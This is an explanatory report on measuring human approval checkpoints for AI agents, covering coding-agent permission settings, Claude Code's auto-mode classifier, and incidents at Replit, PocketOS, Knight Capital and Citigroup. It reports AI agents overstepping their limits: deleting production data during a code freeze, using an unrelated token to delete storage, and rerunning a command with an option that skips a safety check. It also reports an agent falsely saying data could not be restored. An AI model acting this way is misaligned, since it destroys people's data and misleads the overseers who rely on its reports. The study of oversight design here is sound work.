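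Claude also rated calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Anthropic treats these scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements, and an autonomy score can't be converted into a number of checkpoints.

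### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Full auto-approval is a very broad standing permission, so the agent's actions in those sessions have no checkpoint unless someone reviews the work before it takes effect elsewhere.

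Interruptions also increased with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed, which means replacing checkpoints with monitoring.

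That interpretation is plausible, but the data don't establish it. Nobody knows how many of the other 91% of turns a person was watching. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And because Claude Code asks for approval by default, some of the rise in auto-approval may just be people adjusting the product to their taste. (Anthropic's August 2026 data on settings belong with coding agents, below.)

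Pauses are also a poor substitute for checkpoints. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It stopped to get approval or confirmation before an action in only 11% of cases. Other stops were for vague requests (13%) or missing credentials (12%), and a person who supplies a password may not have seen what the agent will do with it.

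The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 to over 45 minutes. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures suggest that people are leaving the agent alone for longer, but again they don't show who could have refused an action.

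### Surveys of practitioners

Surveys can cover systems whose code and logs are private. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom described a system in production or a pilot. Of the 60 who answered a question about how many steps their system runs before a human intervenes, 68% (about 41) said at most ten, and 47% (about 28) said at most four.

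The question asked how many steps a system could run before it needed "user input", and the questionnaire allowed the user to be another piece of software. This probably affects few answers, because only 7.5% of the deployed systems mainly served non-human users. The word "input" is a bigger problem, because input doesn't have to be a review of what the system did. An agent could read a complaint, pay a refund and ask "Is there anything else?" in three steps. This agent would count among the most closely supervised systems in the survey, although nobody saw the payment before it went out.

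The sample is also limited because the researchers recruited through professional networks, online courses and industry events, and made every question optional. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Pan and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

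They also found that 74% of deployed systems relied on "human-in-the-loop" evaluation. This figure is easy to misread because the category covers any manual way of checking quality, including red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail, often before anyone uses it. Only 31 people answered this question.

The interviews give a better view of individual paths. In one company, an agent recommends fixes to engineers who keep online services running, and the engineers carry them out. Six teams limited their agents to reading, so someone else had to make any change. Other teams had a model score the agent's responses, sent the low-confidence ones to experts, and randomly sampled the rest. A survey answer of "yes, humans review it" would not distinguish the responses experts see from those they never see.

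More recent surveys have asked developers what they want and how they make decisions. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) classified 1,535 responses by the highest level of autonomy that a participant would accept for a task. At the median level, AI produces the work, but it takes effect only after the developer explicitly approves it, which is close to the definition of a checkpoint. The highest acceptable level was an optional veto in 10% of responses and full automation in 16%. These are stated preferences, and developers may supervise their agents less than they say they want to.

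Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond to permission prompts. Some set limits in advance, some watched the agent work, and some reviewed the result afterwards. How closely they looked depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The same developer might therefore approve each command one day and let everything through when facing a deadline, so asking her once how she supervises her agent would not give a reliable count.

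Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be approving out of fatigue. A tool that turned ten quick approvals into a permanent allow-rule would remove a checkpoint based on decisions the user may have barely considered.

Some surveys use other units, such as decisions. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software vendor Dynatrace in which humans verified 69% of the decisions made by agents in large enterprises. The similarity to the 68%, 73% and 74% above is probably a coincidence, and the four figures together don't show that people check about 70% of what agents do. The 68% is a share of systems that stop for input within ten steps, the 73% is a share of tool calls with a person somewhere in the transcript, and the 74% is a share of systems whose quality people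 evaluate by hand. In the Dynatrace survey, "verified" could also mean that someone checked a decision after it had taken effect.

### Public documentation

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. This second edition covers fewer agents than the first, in more depth. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public sources and correspondence with companies. They explored some interfaces and demos but ran no experiments on the agents' behavior.

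Two of these fields come closer to a checkpoint count than anything in the other studies. One records which actions need explicit approval, whether an approval covers one action or all later ones, and whether the user can revoke it. This separates permission prompts from standing permissions. The other records whether an agent can affect the real world without human approval, or can be configured to, which is nearly the same as recording whether its minimum count can be zero.

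The entries are brief, averaging 14 words where the researchers found any information. Claude Code's approval entry lists running commands, editing files, and reading files outside the folder where the agent started. According to a separate entry on autonomy, the agent can take several steps without asking when auto-approval is on. Someone who read only the approval entry would overestimate the minimum count.

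Three command-line agents in the index ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as file edits and commands. Four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. On six business platforms, agents can run without any human involvement once an event such as a new email triggers them. Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, and five offer a "watch mode" for critical actions, but these are forms of monitoring.

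Documentation also shows why the count can vary between deployments of the same product. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. The business that sets up the agent decides which applies, and its choice does not appear in HubSpot's public documents.

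The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and only four of the 30 agents' developers provided substantive comments on the drafts. The index uses "None found" when public documents contain no information and "None" when the researchers could confirm that a feature is absent. Counting both as zero would make many agents appear unsupervised when they may only be poorly documented. Staufer and colleagues also excluded agents built for a single domain and those that companies use only internally. Many of the products have probably changed since the end of 2025.

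### One shop measured four ways

These methods can give very different counts, as the online shop from the previous section shows. Its agent pays 900 small refunds a month without human approval, while a clerk and a supervisor must both approve each of the 100 large ones.

| Method | What it might show | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | The $50 threshold and two approval steps | The clerk's setting that approves refunds for repeat customers |
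| The model provider's logs | 1,000 refund requests, each following a customer's complaint | The clerk and supervisor, who act after the request leaves the model |
| Survey | The owner's statement that two people approve large refunds | The browser path, if she has never heard of it |
| Public documentation | That the product allows a business to require approval | Whether this shop does so, and for which refunds |

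A classifier run on the logs could be wrong in both directions here. It might count the customer who wrote the complaint as a human in the loop, and so report human involvement in all 1,000 refunds. It would also miss the two people who can stop a payment.

A researcher could get a better count by combining methods, inspecting the code to find the designed checkpoints and then checking a month of approval records to see which ones were active. But the approval records and the information about what happened to the money belong to the shop, which is the only party that can follow a refund from beginning to end. The model provider sees the request, and the bank sees the payment. Anthropic says it has no reliable way even to link separate API requests into one session.

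### The minimum record

Comparable counts would therefore depend on the records kept by deployers, the organisations that use agents. No standard record appears to exist, so the following is a working proposal. Its first part is an entry for each effect, shown here for a large refund.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Order 1182, refund 1 | Links the request, the decisions and the payment |
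| Effect | $400 paid at 14:32; recoverable for two days | Fixes the end of the path, its value and the reversal window |
| Path | Payment service, using the refund credential | Shows which route the action took |
| Decisions | Clerk, 14:05 to 14:07; supervisor, 14:20 to 14:23; both approved | Shows who decided and how long they had |
| Information shown | Order, amount, account and reason | Lets a rater apply the test for information |
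| Block | Held until both people answered; no timeout | Separates checkpoints from monitoring |
| Standing permission | None | Identifies any rule that let the action through |
| Settings | Version of 3 March | Shows which approval rules applied |

The record should also show whether each decision came from a person, a rule, a timeout or another agent. Otherwise, an automatic reply in AutoGen could look like a person's approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes approval checkpoints, monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. A record that labels all four "human oversight" would be of little use for counting. The Consensus also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so the record needs the settings version, since a count from March may not apply in June.

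Refusals need their own entries because a refused action often has no effect to record. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. If a customer receives money after the clerk refused the refund, the record should show whether the agent bypassed her or someone else approved a new request.

The second part of the record is a list of open paths, meaning every path the agent could use. The minimum count depends on all of them, but a log of effects contains only those the agent has used. For each path, the deployer would record the credential involved, the designed count, and the date someone last tested whether a refusal stops the action. In the shop, the browser path belongs on this list even if no refund has ever gone through it.

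Deployers could publish a summary instead of the full entries, since outsiders mainly need the number and total value of effects with zero, one, two or more checkpoints, the lowest count on any open path, and the dates covered. The full entries may contain customers' details, and the times of each decision could be used to monitor employees. Job titles can replace names. Deployers would also need to agree on which effects to count.

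An auditor could compare the shop's summary with the payment service's statement. If the statement listed 1,004 refunds and the shop's record only 1,000, four refunds would have no recorded path, and the auditor could start by investigating those.

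## Coding agents

Software teams already have a partial record of these checkpoints, because their tools log who wrote and who accepted each code change. That makes it fairly easy to count the people between an agent's new code and the running product. But a coding agent can also run commands, which can reach live data without going through any of the steps that apply to code.

### From new code to running software

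Suppose the online shop asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in the program that calculates refunds. The output is the agent's edit to a file, and the effect is the first customer refund that the new code calculates.

| Step | What happens in the shop | Human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The developer sees the changed lines and accepts or refuses them | 1 |
| Commit | The agent saves the edit as an entry in the project's history | 0 |
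| Pull request | A colleague reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the main code | 1 |
| Automated tests | Software runs the new code on sample refunds and blocks it if any come out wrong | 0 |
| Deployment approval | An engineer looks through the merged changes and releases them to the live site | 1 |
| Staged release | The new code handles 5% of refunds at first, then all of them | 0 |

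The workflow is designed to have three human checkpoints. The permission prompt counts as one because the developer sees the exact lines of the edit and can stop it by refusing. The commit would add another only if someone reviewed the change again before saving it.

Deployment approval is the least likely of the three to count as a checkpoint. An engineer who sees only "Release version 4.12?" for a release containing sixty changes has no information about the rounding fix, so her approval doesn't count and the total drops to two. The total is also two on teams that automatically release whatever passes the tests.

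A staged release limits the damage from a fault but doesn't add a checkpoint, because some customers have already received a wrong refund by the time anyone notices. If the team spots the fault at the 5% stage, it affects about one refund in twenty instead of all of them.

### The path with production credentials

Coding agents do much of their work through the shell, the text interface for running programs on a computer. A shell command takes effect as soon as it runs. If the developer's computer has a credential for the shop's production database (the live one, with customers' orders), one command can delete those orders. Because the command doesn't change the code, neither the colleague who reads pull requests nor the engineer who approves releases sees it.

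The permission prompt is the only checkpoint left on this path, so the designed count is one. If the developer has given the agent standing permission to run such commands, the count is zero. The same agent in the same shop can therefore run commands on the order database with no human check, even though three people would check a rounding fix before it took effect.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of cases in which Claude Code went beyond what an employee wanted. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, it tried to restructure a production database. In an example adapted from the log, a release command failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check.

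### What users' settings do to the count

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could turn off these prompts, or write an allow-rule that let certain commands run without one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

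An allow-rule that lets the agent run a program that tidies code layout carries little risk. But 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python. Anthropic considers the interpreter rules practically the same as allowing everything, since a Python script can delete files or contact a web service just as a shell command can.

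If both percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about 24% of users have broad rules. Either way, a developer with a Python rule may still see many prompts for other commands. Her average number of checkpoints could stay close to one while her minimum is zero, because the agent can use Python to do things that would otherwise require her approval.

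The other figures use different units, so they can't be added together. Some 62% of all users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, though that click may cover only one kind of command. Permission checks were off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions. In those sessions, the operated count for a command began at zero, although users can change the mode partway through.

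For the shop, turning the checks off reduces the count from three to two for the rounding fix and from one to zero for a command against the order database. The fix still has to go through the pull request and the deployment approval.

These figures don't show what the agents could reach. A developer who turns off the checks inside a disposable copy of a computer that holds no credentials risks little. To know in how many sessions an agent could reach live data without a human check, Anthropic would have to combine the settings with a list of the credentials on each machine.

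### From a person to an automated check

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check, not the user, decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic said it made the change because users approve 97% of permission prompts, probably often by reflex, and because the check caught more dangerous commands than people did in its tests. Large companies and API customers kept the old default for the time being, and users who had set their own default kept theirs. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the new default to most of its Claude apps.

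According to Anthropic, auto mode allows the agent to read and search. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review them later in the project's history. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second model that judges whether the user has authorised the action. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, erring towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reconsiders with step-by-step reasoning. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision.

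When a developer who approved each command by hand switches to auto mode, the number of human checkpoints falls from one to zero. A developer with a rule allowing every Python command already had no human checkpoint for Python and still has none, but auto mode suspends such broad rules, so those commands are now checked automatically. The shop's rounding fix is an edit, so it no longer triggers a permission prompt and no classifier checks it. The first person to see it is the colleague who reads the pull request.

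Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and it let through 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 27%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that the researchers examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (the pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history.

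After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. This helps when an agent keeps attempting blocked actions, but not when the classifier wrongly allows a command on the first attempt.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Still, the results are some evidence that replacing a person with software does not necessarily make an agent more dangerous. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review changes to important production systems themselves, and calls auto mode "not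 a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases.

With the prompts gone, more depends on reviewing the pull request. Anthropic describes research agents at Nuro that work overnight and return finished pull requests for people to review by morning. Team and enterprise users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. If the same reviewers spend the same total time on them, each request gets about a fifth less time. The 25% figure doesn't measure how closely anyone reads the changes, and an approved, merged pull request looks the same in the log whether the reviewer spent an hour on it or ten seconds.

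### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build and publish software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app there in July 2025. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. On 18 July he wrote on X that the agent had deleted the entire database during the freeze. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

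Lemkin evidently meant these instructions to work as a checkpoint, but no software enforced them, so he had no working checkpoints when he believed he had one.

At the time, Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. A command that the agent ran while developing the app therefore changed the live data immediately. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible.

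The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself. A user who believes such a false claim may stop trying while the data can still be recovered. Lemkin later said that the app was only a demo, though it held real data, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

Many reports repeated the agent's statement, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The model wrote this after the deletion, in reply to Lemkin's questions, so it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, and the shared database is a better explanation.

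Masad promised to separate the development and production databases, improve the tools for restoring data, and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a development database, and for most apps the agent can view production data only through a read-only copy. Replit thus prevented the agent from changing production data in most apps without adding a human checkpoint.

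### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post on X a day later. He had been using Cursor, a programming tool whose built-in agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a company that hosts software and databases.

The steps, as told by Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, were as follows:

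1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when a credential did not match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database on Railway.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
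4. It sent Railway one request to delete the volume. The volume held production data, and Railway carried out the request at once.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane could find no backup less than three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and he spent the day helping the companies reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

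Railway had no human checkpoint on this path. A person deleting a volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change her mind, but a request sent directly by a program took effect immediately. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms this difference in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It is less clear whether there was a checkpoint on Cursor's side. Crane mentions no permission prompt in his post and does not give his approval settings, so a prompt may have been missing, switched off or never meant to appear.

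Crane did have written rules for the agent. One, which the agent quoted back to him, prohibited destructive commands in Git, the program that keeps a project's history, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule did not cover Railway. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement has to come from the systems an agent connects to.

Nobody at PocketOS would have listed this path as open, because nobody knew that the token could delete anything. Crane blames Railway for giving every such token full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens with narrower powers, but admits that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Both accounts are reasons to test what a credential can do rather than rely on what it was made for.

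Later reports conflict on several points:

- **The date.** A report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives Friday, 25 April, but that day was a Saturday. Crane writes of a Friday afternoon, the day after 23 April, so the deletion took place on 24 April.
- **The companies.** Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic. Anthropic supplied only the model.
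- **The loss.** The entry in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records significant data loss. Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back.

The recovery was possible because Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The reversal window was therefore open throughout, but Crane did not know this for three days, and the recovery could not undo Saturday's disruption to his customers. Railway has since applied its website's 48-hour delay to direct requests, which lengthens the reversal window but leaves the checkpoint count at zero.

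Other companies have put the human check in the tool that would carry out the damage. Prisma, which makes software for working with databases, now blocks the most destructive commands when it detects that they come from an agent, until a human explicitly consents. This protects the data even if the user has switched off every approval prompt in the agent. However, it works only if the software recognises the agent, and it would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent sent its request straight to the hosting company. Prisma considers such warnings insufficient and argues for a design in which nobody can start the catastrophic action at all.

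### The 48,000 files, September 2026

In the third case, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported his claim on 25 September 2026. He is the only witness, and his post has since disappeared.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives more detail. The developer was repairing software that analyses historical prices of stock options. He asked the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test environment, which he called the "mirror".

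The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like a folder but points to another folder, and these pointed to the developer's working files. When the agent deleted the old mirror, it followed the junctions and deleted what it found there. It deleted about 55,550 files, only some 7,300 of which it was meant to delete. The agent apparently used a cleanup script it had written itself, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a summary on a French site for programmers.

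The deletion also destroyed most of the project's Git data. Git could still list the names of thousands of files but no longer had their contents. The edits that auto mode allows are supposed to be safe because the developer can undo them from the Git history, but here the history was on the same computer as the files and was deleted along with them. Reddit users criticised the developer for having no copy elsewhere, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

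The agent's script acted on the computer's own file system, with no outside service in between. None of these reports establishes whether Claude Code asked the developer before it ran the script, or whether he was using the automated check that had become the default six weeks earlier. A prompt might not have helped much, because it would have shown him a script for emptying a test folder, as he had asked, with no sign that the folder led to his working files. He would have had the time, authority and ability to block the script, but not the information he needed, so the count of human checkpoints for those files would still have been zero.

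The classifier in auto mode would have had a similar problem. It does not receive the results of the agent's tool calls, so it could not have used a folder listing to detect that the folders were junctions.

Watching the agent would not have helped much either. The script deleted about 540 files a second, so a developer who took ten seconds to notice and stop it would have lost more than 5,000. To give him a real choice, the software would have needed to work out where each pointer led before deleting anything, and then show him that most of the files on the list were outside the mirror.

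## Trading and payment agents

Trading software can act faster than the script that deleted 540 files a second. In August 2012, a fault at the American brokerage Knight Capital produced more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. A person spending five seconds approving each trade would have needed about 230 days without a break.

A single trade often passes through no human checkpoints, and regulators do not treat this as unusual. *Final Notice* (2024), in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Citigroup over a trading error, uses the EU's definition of algorithmic trading, which covers orders whose timing, price or quantity a computer sets with "limited or no human intervention". People make decisions before the trade, when they give a strategy standing permission and set its limits, or afterwards, when they monitor the results and can switch the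 system off.

### From signal to settlement

Suppose an investment firm runs a program that places an order for 10,000 shares in a company whenever the price falls 2% in a day. The output is the order, and the effect is the trade on the exchange, because the firm owes the money once the trade is made.

| Stage | What happens | Who or what acts | Human checkpoints per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Managers approve the strategy and set its limits | People | 0 |
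| Signal | The program detects the 2% fall | Software | 0 |
| Order | The program asks for 10,000 shares | Software, or a trader who must confirm | 0 or 1 |
| Pre-trade controls | Limits on price, size and capital reject bad orders | Software | 0 |
| Slicing and routing | An algorithm splits the order into small ones and sends them out | Software | 0 |
| Execution | The exchange matches each small order with a seller | Software | The effect occurs |
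| Monitoring | Staff watch the firm's positions and can stop the program | People | 0 |
| Settlement | Shares and money change hands, usually a day or two later | Mostly software | 0 |

A trader who confirms an order for 10,000 shares is a checkpoint for every smaller order the software splits it into, as long as the software cannot buy more than 10,000 shares in total.

The reversal window is short. A kill switch cancels pending orders but does not undo completed trades. A firm that has bought the wrong shares can sell them, but only at the market price at that time.

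### The rules on pre-trade controls

In the United States, the main rule is Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. According to the SEC's ruling on Knight, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), these brokers' controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with the wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. The price and size limits can apply to each order or to all orders over a short period, so a rapid series of small orders can also trigger them.

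The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has similar requirements. According to the FCA's summary, firms must have pre-trade limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages, monitor their trading in real time, and have "kill functionality" that cancels all unexecuted orders immediately. A designated senior manager must authorise each new or substantially changed trading system.

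As the two regulators describe the rules, neither set requires a person to approve individual orders. The human decisions they do require are about the system as a whole. Under the American rule, for instance, the chief executive must certify every year that the broker's controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. By mistake, the document stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and the chief executive did not notice.

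### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight used a router called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012, a Knight technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing new code. The new code used a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, to activate a new function. The same flag had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it still did so on the server the technician missed.

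Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once it had filled an order. Knight moved that counter to another part of the program in 2005 and did not retest the old code. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server therefore kept sending small orders for each of the 212 customer orders it handled, long after it had filled them. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

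Human approval of the customers' orders would not have prevented this. The 212 orders were genuine, so a careful reviewer would have approved them all, and the fault occurred afterwards. Catching it required comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Only software could have done that fast enough, and Knight had no control that did so.

Knight did have a warning. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

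The staff had enough time to respond, almost an hour and a half, but trading did not depend on anyone answering the emails. The emails also contained little information, since they named a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier and did not identify any order at risk. This path had zero checkpoints, and that would have been true even if someone had read all 97 emails. The emails could have been useful for monitoring if Knight had assigned someone to respond to them.

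The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a "simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the incident. A second technician would have had to check only eight servers, rather than millions of orders. That check would have been a human checkpoint on the code change, like a pull request review, but each trade would still have had zero human checkpoints.

Monitoring also failed. Senior staff saw a large position building when the market opened, but their monitoring tool sent no automated alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders.

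Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began activating Power Peg as well. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

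### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London-based brokerage wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the total in only one field. The data feed for that field was not working, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

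A warning box then appeared with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the "soft" warnings without scrolling down. One message should have shown the basket's total value, but because of the missing data it showed only that the value could not be found. The trader overrode the warnings.

The trader clicked OK on a second box, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", which did show the total of the remaining orders. It was about $196 billion, some 3,400 times what the trader intended to sell.

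The FCA's figures show what stopped the rest:

| Stage | Human or automatic | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | | | $444bn |
| Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override | Automatic | $248bn | $196bn |
| Soft warnings and final confirmation | Human | $0 | $196bn |
| Orders that the trading system did not accept | Automatic | $7bn | $189bn |
| Suspensions once trading had begun | Automatic | $163bn | $24.6bn |

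The published figures in the last row do not subtract exactly. The automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value. An algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, so only $1.4 billion had gone through when the trader cancelled the rest at 09:10, about 14 minutes after the start. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

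Unlike Knight's emails, both boxes held the order until someone clicked. The first box fails the information part of the test because the trader would have had to scroll through about 40 screens to read every message, and the most useful figure was missing. The second passes all four parts because it gave the total, set no deadline and allowed the trader to refuse. But it does not add a checkpoint here, because the trader was rechecking their own entry mid-task.

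If an AI agent had prepared the basket and asked this trader to confirm it, the final box would have counted as one human checkpoint, but the same click would still have let $196 billion of orders through. The FCA does not explain why the trader accepted that figure. One plausible reason is that the trader had just seen what looked like the correct total and treated everything after it as routine.

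Staff monitoring the trading did not stop it either. The software generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the team that normally handled them was on leave. The desk covering for that team did not escalate the alerts. It was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and looking for the cause by calling other desks and reading the news.

The trader was the first to find the mistake, after noticing a strange figure on another risk screen at 09:07, and needed several attempts to cancel the orders. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

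A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, and the London desk got the same limit 11 days after the error. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the PRA, Britain's banking supervisor, fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

### Financial regulators on AI agents

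The software at Knight and Citigroup carried out fixed instructions. An agent built on a language model can also choose what to trade, so a preset limit may stop an order that is too large but not a bad trade within the limit.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerages, added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report in December 2025 (FINRA, 2025). Among the risks of agents, it listed "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" and going beyond the scope the user intended. It also warned that complicated, multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace afterwards.

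*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later post by FINRA executive Ruppert, described the kinds of agent that brokerages were beginning to explore. They included "trade execution agents", which analyse the market, devise strategies and carry out trades with varying levels of human oversight. The post created no new requirements and reminded firms that existing securities law still applies. A broker's automatic limits should therefore also cover an agent's orders.

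FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, goes further. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), a quarter of FINRA's member firms have now told the regulator that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. For agents, FINRA suggests narrow system access, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests that agents have no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems.

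An agent without access to the trading system can only recommend a trade, and a person has to decide whether to place the order. But such limits are suggested practices rather than rules, and some brokerages already offer their customers agents that trade. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on a House committee have asked the SEC for its view of these services, which they say raise "serious questions for investor protection".

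### Robinhood's trading agents

The largest live trial so far appears to be at Robinhood, an American brokerage for ordinary investors, which in May 2026 let customers connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that at the end of September the company began offering built-in agents, running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. A customer can type "Buy $200 of Ford stock", or set up a "Loop" that checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions hold.

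According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the built-in agents have trade approvals on by default, so the customer reviews each trade before it goes ahead. This review is the one human checkpoint, and turning approvals off removes it.

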